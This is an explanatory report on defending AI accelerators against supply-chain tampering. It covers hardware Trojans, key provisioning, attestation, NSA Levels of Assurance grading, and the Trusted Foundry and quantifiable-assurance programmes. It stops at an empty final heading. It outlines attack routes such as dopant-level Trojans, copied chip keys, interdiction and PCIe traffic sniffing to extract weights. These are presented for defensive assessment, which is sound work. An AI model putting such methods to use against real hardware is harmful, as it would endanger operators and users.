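# Protecting AI accelerators against supply-chain tampering: hardware assurance and attestation for clouds, governments and AI labs

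## How an AI accelerator is built and delivered, and the basic terms

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, together with its memory and package. Examples include graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Many companies in several countries handle each accelerator before it reaches a data centre. Any of them could in principle alter the chip, the server around it, or the firmware, which is low-level software stored on a device to start and control it. Supply-chain tampering means making such changes deliberately. It worries the owners of AI models because accelerators directly process model weights and users' data, and because software running on an altered chip has few ways to detect the alteration.

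Hardware assurance is justified confidence that a device works as specified and contains nothing an adversary added or changed. This confidence comes partly from examining suppliers, designs and finished silicon, and partly from attestation, in which a device sends a signed report of its identity and firmware to someone who checks it. These methods catch different kinds of tampering, largely because of the order in which companies build a chip and load its secrets.

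No industry standard divides that process into stages. Matthew Areno, an Intel engineer, acknowledged this at a meeting of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recorded in *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025). Areno uses seven stages of his own. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025) adapts them into eight, from concept to end of life.

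### Design, masks and wafers

Engineers write a chip's logic as code in a hardware description language. Design software turns that code into a netlist (a list of logic gates and the wires between them) and then into a layout, the layered drawing that a factory prints. Hardly any company writes the whole design itself. Flashbots, a blockchain research organisation, points out in *ZTEE* that chip designers often license parts such as memory controllers and clock circuits from specialist firms, and that the design software comes from a handful of vendors who keep its workings secret.

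Each of these contributors could plant a hardware Trojan, a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's circuitry. A rogue employee can add one at any level of the design, according to *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (2022). The design software can insert one while converting code into gates, and a purchased block can already contain one. Vendors sell blocks as code, netlists or finished layouts, and code gives an attacker the most freedom. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, Jason Oberg, co-founder of the hardware-security firm Cycuity, says there is little transparency about how secure licensed blocks are. The owner of a design may also send the code or netlist to an external design house to draw the layout. HiPEAC's *Cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains* includes this hand-off in its account of the chain.

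The layout then goes to a mask shop, which makes a photomask for each layer. The mask is the stencil through which the foundry (the chip factory) projects a pattern onto a silicon wafer. Staff have legitimate reasons to edit design files at this stage, such as correcting shapes to print accurately, so an insider who wants to tamper with a file already has access.

NVIDIA, the best-known accelerator designer, owns no foundry. According to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the company uses foundries such as TSMC and Samsung for wafers and buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the products. Most of this chain is in Asia, and the suppliers buy most of the raw materials. No single company sees the whole chain, according to Daniel O'Loughlin of the chip designer Qualcomm, in a conference talk summarised by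 the industry's trade association, SEMI (2026).

Researchers disagree about which party to distrust. *ATTRITION* (2022), a paper on evading Trojan detection, assumes that the design house and test facility are honest and the foundry is dishonest. Rekhi and Amberiadis's group distrust the designer most. They rate the threat of Trojan insertion at 10 when the designer, the manufacturer and the integrator (who combines in-house and purchased blocks) all collude. The rating falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. They reason that a designer knows which inputs almost never occur and can make a Trojan wait for one of them, while a manufacturer has to fit extra circuitry into a finished layout, where inspectors have a better chance of finding it.

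Rekhi and colleagues stress that the ratings only rank and are not measurements. The argument also has a gap, because a foundry can make a "dopant-level" Trojan by changing the chemical treatment of transistors already in the layout, which adds no circuitry. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the available countermeasures and finds none sufficient alone. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) draws on that survey and adds that nobody can patch a dopant-level Trojan, a malicious purchased block or a swapped die once the chip is in service.

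### Memory, packaging, testing and keys

The processor die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, is only one part of the accelerator. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* also counts high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging, the substrate underneath and the board. Packaging plants place the die and several stacks of memory side by side and wire them together. Model weights pass constantly between the die and the memory, so a tampered memory stack could corrupt them. A worker at the packaging plant could also exchange one die for another. Rekhi and colleagues treat packaging as the point after which nobody can insert a Trojan, which is right for circuitry inside a die but does not rule out such an exchange.

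Test engineers check chips against their specifications before and after packaging. These tests look for missing or faulty functions, and a Trojan that activates only on a rare input causes neither. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) considers a foundry or block vendor that makes arithmetic circuits degrade early, so that the chip passes its final tests but later makes errors in use. Rekhi and colleagues nonetheless call testing a critical stage. Although testers cannot add a Trojan, a corrupt test house can pass chips without examining them.

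In the next step, provisioning, the manufacturer or a contractor places secrets, keys and certificates in the chip. The most sensitive item is a secret key, unique to that chip, which the chip will later use to sign reports about itself. Some manufacturers generate the key on a separate machine and burn it into the chip's fuses, tiny links that an electric current changes permanently. Flashbots objects that whoever generates a key this way can keep a copy. Anyone with a copy could run an unprotected computer, sign reports as if they came from the real chip, and read whatever users then encrypted to it. Inspecting the silicon might not reveal this, because copying a key doesn't change the circuitry.

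A chip can instead generate its own key from electrical noise, so no outsider needs to see it. Someone who holds the chip before its defences are active might still extract the key. Flashbots estimates that as many as ten parties may have access to the chip during packaging, testing and the other steps before delivery.

### Boards, servers, transit and scrap

Contract manufacturers mount the packaged chip on a board, usually with flash memory that holds firmware. Server makers then combine boards with host processors, network cards and a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets operators manage the server remotely. An adversary at this stage may be able to compromise the system without changing the accelerator's silicon, by loading altered firmware, fitting an extra component or replacing the BMC's software. The final owner may not deal directly with the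 chip's designer. NVIDIA's direct customers, for example, include server makers, system integrators and distributors.

Freight companies and distributors hold the equipment next, which creates an opportunity for interdiction, meaning intercepting goods in transit to alter or replace them. Governments sometimes add stops, and any inspection gives one more party physical access. In February 2026 the United States licensed NVIDIA to ship small numbers of its H200 accelerators to particular customers in China, on condition that the chips are first inspected in the United States.

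Technicians install the servers, and from then on the operator's staff control them. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) cites the Hermes attack as an example of what physical access makes possible. By reading unencrypted traffic on the PCIe connection between a GPU and its host computer, an attacker can extract an entire neural network without changing the chip. Repairs give still more people access to the hardware. Technicians swap boards and reload firmware, and a replacement part may have been used before, with a history its new owner doesn't know.

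Rekhi and colleagues warn that discarded chips often return in new hardware, with worse quality and performance. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) also lists recycling facilities among the places where someone might take a chip apart to learn its design. If an accelerator is scrapped with its keys intact, a reseller could also put it back on the market with a valid identity.

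### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits, called a hash. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and if the function is sound, there is no practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A measurement is a hash of firmware or configuration, recorded so that someone can detect later changes.

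A digital signature uses a pair of keys: a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which the signer publishes. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. A manufacturer's signature on a firmware file therefore shows that someone with the manufacturer's private key signed exactly those bytes. It doesn't show that the code is free of flaws or that the key wasn't stolen.

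A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a certain party or device. Certificates form chains. For example, the manufacturer's root key signs a certificate for a product line's key, which in turn signs a certificate for each chip. A buyer who has obtained the root public key from a reliable source can check every certificate in the chain, down to the one for the chip in the server.

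SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* describes using hashes and signatures to tie design files and manufacturing records to the finished silicon, but overstates the method by crediting it with preventing Trojan insertion. A signature on a factory record shows who vouched for the record, but the factory may have made something else. Certificates are also provisioned after fabrication, so a chip that left the foundry with a Trojan receives a valid certificate like the rest of its batch.

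### What happens at start-up

A chip's root of trust is the small part that its other security checks depend on. Nothing else checks this part, so everyone has to assume it works correctly. It usually consists of permanent start-up code, together with a manufacturer's public key (or a hash of one) in the fuses.

Secure boot uses the root of trust to stop the chip from running code without a valid signature. The chip's permanent code checks the signature on the first piece of firmware before running it, that firmware checks the next piece, and so on.

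Measured boot records the software that loads at startup but does not block any of it by itself. Each stage hashes the next one and adds the result to a protected record before handing over control. Later software can extend the record but cannot rewrite it. The chip can then sign the record and send it out. Caliptra, an open-source root-of-trust design, is one way to build this into a chip.

Suppose a manufacturer signed a firmware version two years ago and later found a serious vulnerability in it. The old signature is still valid, so secure boot accepts that version unless the chip also enforces a minimum version number. Measured boot also lets it run, but records a measurement that identifies it. A verifier, the service or program that checks an attestation report, can compare that measurement with a reference value, the measurement it expects from an approved version. Somebody then has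 to act on a mismatch. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, says the verifier must be able to withhold privileges from a device that fails, because logging reports that nobody reads does nothing for security.

Attestation matters most to customers who rent machines. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area meant to protect code and data from the machine's own operator. Confidential computing means running workloads inside TEEs, with attestation to show that the protection is on. It began on ordinary processors and is now available on accelerators. NVIDIA reported in August 2026 that Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices, now uses NVIDIA GPUs in confidential computing mode. With a TEE, users have to trust the manufacturer instead of the operator. *Research Directions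 for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), which is mainly about Intel's processors, says users have to assume, among other things, that the manufacturer is honest and the design is secure. It adds that these TEEs are not secure against physical attack.

### What buyers ordinarily trust, and four separate questions

Most buyers check very little of this. They rely on the manufacturer's reputation, contracts with their direct suppliers, the operator's control over who may enter the building or log in, and ordinary software security. Relying on reputation makes some sense, because a chip company that shipped a Trojan would risk its whole business, but it offers little protection against one bribed employee. A contract with a server maker also doesn't let the buyer see what happens at the mask shop. The Trusted Computing Group says cloud customers no longer accept leaving hardware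 security solely to the operator and now expect continuous remote proof. How much checking is worth paying for depends on the harm a failure would cause, which the US Department of Defense grades in three Levels of Assurance.

"Can this accelerator be trusted?" is really four questions, and a machine can fail any one of them while passing the other three.

- Is the part genuine? A foundry that secretly makes extra chips and sells them on the side produces parts that work perfectly and that the designer never authorised. Certificates and per-chip keys address this, provided that nobody has copied the keys.
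- Is the circuitry as designed? A genuine chip with a foundry Trojan has a valid certificate and runs approved firmware. Finding the Trojan takes examination of the silicon or special testing, and a Trojan that was already in the design files will match the drawing.
- Is the firmware approved? An authentic, unmodified chip may start a version that its manufacturer has withdrawn. Measured boot and attestation can expose this.
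- Is the running system unaltered? An attacker can break into a machine an hour after it started correctly, or attach a device to its connections. A report about start-up does not cover either event, so the operator has to keep watching the machine and the parts around the accelerator.

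## Choosing the threats to defend against and the level of assurance

No buyer can check an accelerator for every kind of tampering, so an assessor has to decide which attacks are worth paying to stop. The most detailed public method for deciding this comes from the Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC), a US military body for trustworthy hardware and software. Its laboratories belong to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Air Force, the Navy and the Army, according to the NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), a guide to the strictest protections for programmable chips. JFAC wrote the method for custom chips in Department of Defense systems (the department now calls itself the Department of War), but most of the reasoning applies to other buyers.

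The NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022), the founding report of the series, has assessors grade systems and attacks separately on the same scale of three Levels of Assurance (LoA). They grade a system by the harm its failure or subversion would cause, and an attack by the resources it requires and its usefulness to an adversary. A system at LoA2 needs protection against every attack graded LoA1 or LoA2, and one at LoA3 against nearly every feasible attack.

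### Grading the system and its parts

- **LoA1:** Failure would reduce a US government capability in a meaningful way, and subversion could harm US personnel, property or interests. The department's essential operational capabilities remain available.
- **LoA2:** Failure would have grave consequences, and subversion could cause serious harm. Essential capabilities may degrade, but backups can take over and the failure does not cascade across many US or allied systems.
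- **LoA3:** Failure would have extremely grave consequences, and subversion could cause exceptionally grave harm. Either may threaten the government's existence, may spread across many systems and damage overall readiness at once, and will interrupt essential operations.

Systems with less at stake than LoA1 fall outside the guidance, although the NSA suggests that their owners consider LoA1 protections anyway.

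A senior official responsible for the programme grades the whole system. The programme's analysts then work out how the failure of each critical component would affect the system, and look up that component's grade in this table.

| Grade of the whole system | Negligible effect | Partial, acceptable loss | Significant, unacceptable loss | Total mission failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoA1 | No grade | No grade | LoA1 | LoA1 |
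| LoA2 | LoA1 | LoA1 | LoA2 | LoA2 |
| LoA3 | LoA1 | LoA2 | LoA3 | LoA3 |

To give a component a lower grade, analysts must show both that its function is minor and that an adversary who controlled it could not reach anything more important. Subverting even a simple part might be catastrophic, and the NSA gives the example of one that distributes power. The rule is stricter for networked components, which may not have a lower grade than any component that trusts them or shares an unfiltered connection with them.

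The NSA illustrates the process with an aircraft that is LoA3 as a whole but has parts at different levels: LoA1 for the ground speed sensor, LoA2 for the flight controls and LoA3 for encrypted communications. These grades surprised a reader who commented on *Levels of Assurance for DoD Microelectronics* (2022), a post on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog. The surprise is reasonable, because a component in an LoA3 system drops to LoA2 only if its failure causes a partial and acceptable loss, and that is an odd assumption about flight controls unless the aircraft has a backup.

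### Ranking an attack

JFAC ranks attacks on five criteria. Access, technology and investment describe what the adversary needs to carry out an attack. The other two describe how useful the attack is to the adversary. They are the value of its effect and its "targetability", meaning how well the adversary can direct it at a chosen system at a chosen time.

| Criterion | LoA1 attack | LoA2 attack | LoA3 attack |
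|---|---|---|---|
| Access | One easy point, such as an internet-connected network or a foreign-owned supplier | One hard point, such as an isolated network or a person with a security clearance, or several easy points | Several hard points |
| Technology | Public tools and published research | Not publicly available, but practical to build with little risk of failure | Feasible for a known adversary that invests in it |
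| Investment | Up to about six person-years of expert work | Up to 50 person-years across many specialisms | A national programme |
| Value of effect | Disables or takes over a system | Plants a weakness for later use | Makes a system work somewhat worse |
| Targetability | The adversary controls when and where it takes effect | Works on some systems, and the adversary can't choose which | Blind: hard to aim or predict |

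An attack's worst score on any criterion determines its level, so an attack that meets four of the LoA1 criteria but needs an isolated network belongs in LoA2. LoA1 attacks are often the most damaging, despite the low number. They come first because they are cheap and give the adversary a great deal of control, which makes them the most likely.

A hardware Trojan can be an LoA1 attack. For example, an attacker could add one to a memory controller that an accelerator designer licenses from a firm with an internet-connected network. The NSA counts such a network as an easy point of access, whatever other security it has. The attacker can write the extra code with ordinary design software, and a small team might do it in under six person-years. If the Trojan waits for a particular input, the attacker also controls when it acts.

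A foundry could also make arithmetic circuits wear out early. Access is just as easy, but nobody can control when a given chip starts making errors or which customer suffers. The NSA specifically excludes from LoA1 a loss of reliability that has no trigger. This attack is blind and only degrades performance, so it belongs in LoA3, and most buyers following the method would not defend against it.

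A dopant-level Trojan, which alters the chemical treatment of existing transistors, arguably fits both LoA1 and LoA2. The NSA counts published academic research as public technology, which points to LoA1, but it puts techniques in LoA2 if researchers have carried them out successfully and nobody sells tools for them. Two competent assessors could grade the Trojan differently, so a buyer should ask them to write down their reasons.

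The access criterion also does little to distinguish between attacks on commercial accelerators, because it defines any foreign-owned company that services part of the supply chain as an easy point of access. For the US government, that includes TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and Hon Hai, which cover most of the route by which NVIDIA's products reach a data centre. A buyer elsewhere would have to count different companies as foreign, since an American chip designer is foreign to a European ministry. In either case, distinguishing between the attacks depends mostly on the other four criteria.

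Rekhi and colleagues rate a threat higher when more parties collude in it. JFAC's method instead moves an attack that needs several parties to a higher level of assurance, because it takes more resources to arrange, so fewer systems have to defend against it. The two approaches are compatible, and an assessor needs both, because Rekhi and colleagues rate how dangerous a successful plot would be, while JFAC's criteria reflect how likely an adversary is to attempt it.

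JFAC's specialists chose the thresholds, and none of the grades is a measured probability. The investment limits count human labour, so better automated design tools could bring an LoA2 attack within six person-years without any change to the guide. At LoA3, the NSA doesn't expect the table to be enough and calls for an analysis of the particular system. That analysis may rule out attacks that are at once blind, of little value and extremely expensive, but not blind attacks that are cheap.

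### What the August 2026 guides add

JFAC's early guides covered field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that the buyer configures after manufacture by loading a file. On 25 August 2026 the NSA published two reports on application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), whose logic is fixed at manufacture. GPUs and TPUs are ASICs in this broad sense. The difference matters for security because a foundry making a blank FPGA doesn't know which circuit the customer will load, whereas a foundry making an ASIC gets the complete layout from the masks.

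The first report catalogues 18 categories of compromise, including design requirements, IT systems, design software and third-party blocks, according to IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. The FPGA guides list ten, two of which concern an altered single-board computer and changes to the FPGA vendor's own design software, according to the NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023) guide to LoA2. The ASIC report has more categories mostly because the ASIC process is longer. Rambus, which sells memory and security designs for chips, says the report covers the process from netlists and the foundry's process data through wafer manufacture, testing, the loading of chip-specific data, dicing and packaging to delivery. It also covers user documentation, presumably because false instructions could lead an engineer to configure a sound chip insecurely.

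The second report recommends protections at LoA1. Jamison (2026) explains in *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* that it keeps the five criteria. The NSA plans two more reports to complete the set. Unless they request a waiver, programmes must still use suppliers that the department has accredited under the scheme often called Trusted Foundry. Rambus points out that the guide goes further and recommends additional validation of any design or manufacturing work that accredited suppliers don't do.

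The recommendations include controlling who can change design files, planning tests in advance and setting criteria for accepting each version of the design. Design & Reuse's *NSA releases best practices for security in ASIC development*, a post by Matthew Stubbs of the cryptography company PQShield, adds that designers must treat purchased blocks as untrusted and verify them independently. After releasing the layout to the factory, they should also compare it with the approved version to make sure nobody has removed protections. This check is directly relevant to edits made at the mask shop.

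IC News and Rambus describe the guide as a set of options from which each programme chooses, whereas Stubbs writes as though it requires engineers to do all this. The NSA's older *CTR DOD MICROELECTRONICS FPGA LOA1 BEST PRACTICES* also offers a choice of several mitigations for each threat. A buyer therefore learns little from a supplier's claim to "follow the LoA1 guide" unless the supplier also says which options it chose.

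### How far the guides fit a bought accelerator

The ASIC guide fits AI accelerators poorly. According to Rambus, it mainly addresses packages with a single die, and multi-chip modules and 3D packaging are outside its primary scope. An accelerator combines a processor die with stacked memory. Parts of the guide still apply to the processor die, but the guide does not fully cover a swapped die or a tampered memory stack.

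The guide also excludes firmware and software running on the chip, although altered firmware is one of the easiest ways to compromise an accelerator. It treats confidentiality as a separate security matter except where it overlaps with assurance. JFAC cares most about whether a chip in a weapon will work, but for an AI lab the worst outcome may be a chip that works perfectly while leaking model weights.

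Most of the protections have to be applied by the people who design the chip. A company ordering GPUs from a server maker can't audit the source code of a licensed block or decide who may edit the layout. A cloud provider that designs its own accelerators, as Google does with TPUs, can do much more of this. The 2022 report anticipated separate guides for commercial off-the-shelf parts at all three levels, which would suit an ordinary buyer best. The NSA's list of the series, *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, includes the August 2026 reports but no guide for off-the-shelf parts.

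NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026) records the priorities of representatives from industry, universities and government who met in January 2026. These included tiered assurance and guidance for AI hardware and chiplets (small dies that a manufacturer combines in one package).

Buyers can still use the 18 categories in the existing guides as a list of questions for suppliers, such as who reviewed the purchased blocks, who could change the layout after approval, and what evidence supports each answer. The FPGA series also has LoA1 documents on finding counterfeits through screening and cryptographic identities, and the same ideas apply to finished accelerators. The NSA expects programmes to reach LoA1 with commercially available technology. LoA2 and LoA3 may require specialised screening or government-owned designs, and LoA3 programmes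 will probably have to work directly with a JFAC laboratory or other experts, which few private companies can arrange.

### What tampering has come to light

In the best-documented case of interdiction, the NSA itself was the attacker. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA newsletter from June 2010, leaked by Edward Snowden. It describes staff intercepting servers and routers on their way to foreign targets, taking them to a secret location, installing implants and sending them on. One implanted device contacted the agency after several months. An accompanying photograph shows staff opening a Cisco box. Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, complained to President Obama. This is close to an ideal attack by JFAC's criteria, because goods in transit are easy to reach, the implant gives the attacker control, and the shipping label identifies the target.

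Counterfeit parts are far more common. In 2012 the US Senate Armed Services Committee reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeits in the military supply chain over two years, involving more than a million parts. In 2024 a US court sentenced Onur Aksoy to six and a half years in prison for selling counterfeit Cisco equipment, some of which had reached systems supporting military aircraft.

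Most counterfeiters want money, and their products tend to be unreliable rather than malicious. In 2020 the security firm F-Secure examined two counterfeit Cisco switches and found no back door, but the counterfeiters had bypassed the checks meant to reject fake hardware. Buyers should therefore expect a determined spy agency to try to bypass such checks too.

The most famous allegation of hardware tampering remains unproven. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had arranged for factories to add tiny chips to server motherboards made for Supermicro, an American company, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg said the chips communicated with the baseboard management controller. It relied on 17 unnamed sources.

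Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in unusual detail. Apple suggested the reporters might have confused the story with a 2016 incident in which Apple found an infected driver on one Supermicro server in a laboratory. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Supermicro hired an outside firm to test its motherboards, including samples of those in the story, and the firm found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected.

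Company denials alone would not disprove the story, since victims have commercial and sometimes legal reasons to keep quiet. The stronger reason for doubt is that nobody has publicly produced one of the alleged implants, even though they were said to be separate components on boards that many people owned. An assessor therefore shouldn't count the story as a confirmed case.

The technique is feasible. In 2019 the researcher Monta Elkins soldered a two-dollar chip onto the board of a Cisco firewall and used it to gain control of the device, with equipment costing less than $200. The attack required only public technology and minimal investment, so an added board component should count as an LoA1 threat whether or not Bloomberg's report was right.

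There is less evidence of tampering with the silicon itself. In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported an undocumented way into the ProASIC3, a supposedly secure FPGA. Its manufacturer, Microsemi, denied building in a way to bypass the chip's security and pointed to an internal test feature. An undocumented test feature can be dangerous, but it is not evidence that an outsider altered the design.

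No public case of a malicious circuit in a data-centre accelerator appears to have been confirmed. This fits the assessment by MITRE (2014), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, which rates malicious functions in an ASIC as low in likelihood and high in severity. But the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety, because very few buyers examine their silicon, and experiments with deliberately planted Trojans show that ordinary tests easily miss them. Interdiction and counterfeits, by contrast, leave traces that customs officers, repair technicians and whistleblowers can find. A buyer with limited money should still start with firmware, boards and deliveries, where tampering is cheaper and is known to have happened.

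### Grading one accelerator for three uses

Suppose that three organisations buy the same GPU server. The grades below apply the NSA's criteria to invented cases, and none is official.

If a cloud provider rents the server to companies that run chatbots, it can move their work to another machine when the server fails. The failure harms no US government capability, so the system falls below LoA1 and the guidance does not strictly apply. Adopting LoA1 protections would still be sensible, partly because anyone with an account on a public service could try to send the input that triggers a Trojan. If a government agency came to rely on the service for something important, the system would rise to LoA1, or higher if the agency had no alternative.

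An air-defence programme uses the server to identify incoming missiles. Neighbouring batteries can take over if it fails, so the consequences would be grave but contained, and the system is LoA2. The server can't identify anything without the accelerators, so they are LoA2 too. If the server were part of a nuclear early-warning system with no substitute, both the system and the accelerators would probably be LoA3. If the server only predicted when the launchers needed maintenance, the accelerators could drop to LoA1, provided they had no unfiltered connection to the equipment that fires the missiles.

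Keeping the system off the internet removes one route for a trigger but leaves others. The NSA notes that a change in the operating environment can act as a trigger if the environment is distinctive. The radar signal reflected by an enemy aircraft could be such a change.

The LoA scale fits least well when an AI lab uses thousands of these servers to train a frontier model. A failed training run wastes the lab's time and money, which alone would leave the system below LoA1. Subversion could do more harm, because an adversary might steal the finished weights or corrupt a model that many organisations will later use. Read literally, LoA3 is hard to justify because it requires that the failure *will* interrupt essential military operations. LoA2 is the nearest match for a model with serious military or hacking abilities, but the lab would have to add theft as a separate threat. The security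 levels proposed for AI labs deal with theft more directly.

The rule on networked components is most demanding in this third case. The accelerators constantly exchange data and rely on what they receive, so they all need the same grade, as do the network cards and switches that connect them. This applies even though the lab could grade a single accelerator LoA1 from the table alone, because losing one among thousands has a negligible effect. The lab therefore can't protect a small inner group and buy the rest on the open market.

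LoA2 also means planning for an adversary who can spend 50 person-years on the attack and corrupt a small office in the United States or an employee with a security clearance. The NSA has not yet published its LoA2 guide for ASICs, so for now the lab would have to adapt the 2023 guide for programmable chips.

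## Buying from trusted or verified sources

After grading the threats, a buyer has to decide whose chips to accept and on what proof. The US Department of Defense has tried two approaches. Its Trusted Foundry programme accredits the people and plants that make a chip. Its newer approach, quantifiable assurance, accepts commercial plants and gathers evidence about each chip during design and manufacture. The department developed both mainly for custom chips, so neither quite suits an accelerator that anyone can order, but a private buyer faces the same choice between trusting a supplier and checking a product.

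### Trusted Foundry: accrediting people and plants

According to *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025), the US Department of Defense and the NSA set up the Trusted Foundry program in 2004, and IBM won a ten-year contract as the only secure foundry. By 2007 the program also covered firms that design, assemble, test and package chips. These firms got no guaranteed orders, but they could use their trusted status when bidding.

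The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), an agency of the department, now runs the scheme. Its public description, *Trusted Supplier Program*, lists eight services that DMEA accredits separately, including design, mask-making, wafer manufacture, packaging, testing and brokering. DMEA assesses the integrity of a supplier's people and processes. The supplier must keep a chain of custody (a record of who has held the chips at each point) and protect the chips from tampering and reverse engineering.

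DoD's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024), a department-wide instruction, requires custom chips for critical systems to come from accredited suppliers. If no accredited supplier is available, the head of the military service or agency concerned must approve another source.

A panel of 27 experts from government, industry and universities was much more doubtful than DMEA, which says that trusted sources prevent tampering. The panel's chair, the Air Force's chief scientist, presented its conclusions to Congress in *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023). The panel says the scheme mainly keeps classified designs away from unauthorised people, and assumes without checking that a plant's normal controls keep the chips unaltered. It considers it reasonable to assume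 that staff with security clearances have not subverted the process, but says this cannot be proved.

The panel has the better argument. Vetting makes it harder to recruit an insider, and a custody record makes it harder to swap a chip, but accrediting a plant doesn't include checking its products for hardware Trojans.

The biggest drawback of Trusted Foundry has been its reliance on old technology. IBM lost interest in making chips and paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over the business. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing processes below 12 nanometres. (Chipmakers name manufacturing generations in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones.) The Defense Department nevertheless gave the company another ten-year contract in 2023, for chips at 12 nanometres and above. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators use a newer process, in the 4-nanometre class.

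### Quantifiable assurance: evidence about the product

In May 2020 a senior defence official told an industry forum that Trusted Foundry had failed. The department would move to "zero trust", which means assuming that nothing it buys is safe until someone has checked it. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense’s Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022), a report by the department's inspector general, describes the three parts of the new method:

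1. The programme buying the chip analyses the possible threats, in numbers where it can.
2. It plans countermeasures and justifies any risk that remains.
3. Independent assessors check that the analysis and the plan are complete and correct.

Much of the evidence comes from records that chipmakers already keep for quality control. In Coleman's examples, an unexplained production delay might mean that somebody had an opportunity to tamper with a batch, and process records can show whether the plant treated the department's wafers differently from other customers' or made more chips than the department ordered. Engineers can also lay out a circuit to prevent or expose an added Trojan.

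The department tested the method in a pilot called Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes. BAE and Raytheon, two defence contractors, designed three chips, and Intel and GlobalFoundries made them. All four companies delivered the data that the government asked for, and they were already recording all of it except country of origin. The reviewers found inconsistencies, gaps and undetected vulnerabilities.

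The pilot covered only LoA1 threats, the lowest of the department's three grades, and left out packaging. Companies delivered data in different formats, which slowed the analysis. Some makers of design software wouldn't let reviewers see the software's output without a non-disclosure agreement.

An earlier project to build a chip for military GPS receivers had a worse version of this problem. The contractors had to hand over all their design information, but licensing terms kept some critical purchased blocks out of the files, which limited reviewers' ability to rebuild the design and verify it independently. The department therefore had the weakest evidence about purchased blocks, which are among the easiest places to hide a Trojan.

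Nobody has a reliable figure for the cost. The president's 2022 budget requested $509.2 million for the department's microelectronics modernisation programme, including $243.2 million for secure design and developing quantifiable assurance. Coleman's panel could not work out how much the department was spending on the method, and asked what it would add to the budgets of individual programmes. Estimates for equipping a commercial plant to protect classified designs run from $200 million to $5 billion. The panel said that, without further analysis, these estimates were "not credible".

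### Why it is hard to prove the two equivalent

The DoD inspector general's 2022 report found that the department had plans, funding and laboratories for quantifiable assurance but no finished standards. It had missed a legal deadline of 1 January 2021. Officials told the inspector general that they had only started in earnest in July 2020, and also blamed the pandemic and staff turnover.

The department had wanted the NSA to lead the work jointly with a Navy laboratory, but the NSA declined in April 2021 because it couldn't expand its capacity in time. The inspector general also found that the official responsible for microelectronics had no authority to prioritise programmes when the laboratories were short of capacity.

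A deputy under secretary of defense objected to the report, arguing that the department couldn't plan a transition until somebody had proved that the new method gave the required protection. In a letter, the department said this protection had to be "equal to or greater than" that of Trusted Foundry. The congressional committee that later ordered the expert review quoted the letter and feared that this requirement was an "insurmountable hurdle".

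The committee was right to worry, because proving equivalence requires a common scale. Coleman's panel concluded that people can evaluate assurance using evidence but cannot measure it, and called "quantifiable assurance" a misnomer. The two methods also have different purposes, since Trusted Foundry mostly protects secrets and quantifiable assurance mostly protects chips from alteration.

Nobody has published a figure for how much tampering gets past accredited suppliers, so there is no baseline either. The department could plant test Trojans in both kinds of production and count how many each method catches. This would be useful, but the result would apply only to the kinds of Trojan the testers had thought of.

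The panel recommended using both methods, with independent checks on commercial production and extra controls for classified or export-controlled designs. It also argued that the department had been protecting the wrong stages. It considered design, packaging, testing and configuration the riskiest stages, and mask and wafer production in a modern plant the safest, because an alteration there would be extremely hard to hide. Rekhi and colleagues similarly consider a dishonest designer more dangerous than a dishonest manufacturer.

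These ratings are expert judgements, and dopant-level Trojans are a reason to be less confident that foundries are safe. Some of the panel's members worked for Intel, IBM and Qualcomm, which have a commercial interest in how the department buys chips. But the panel's point about priorities holds as long as other stages are easier to attack than foundries, even if foundries aren't perfectly safe.

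Department policy has since moved towards the panel's position. DoD's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) lets programmes use accredited suppliers, "evidence-based assurance" or another risk-based method that the head of their service or agency approves. The evidence includes test results, security features, measures against counterfeits, the handling of purchased blocks and accreditation itself. Custom chips must still come from accredited suppliers when these are available.

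### Why accelerators fit accreditation poorly

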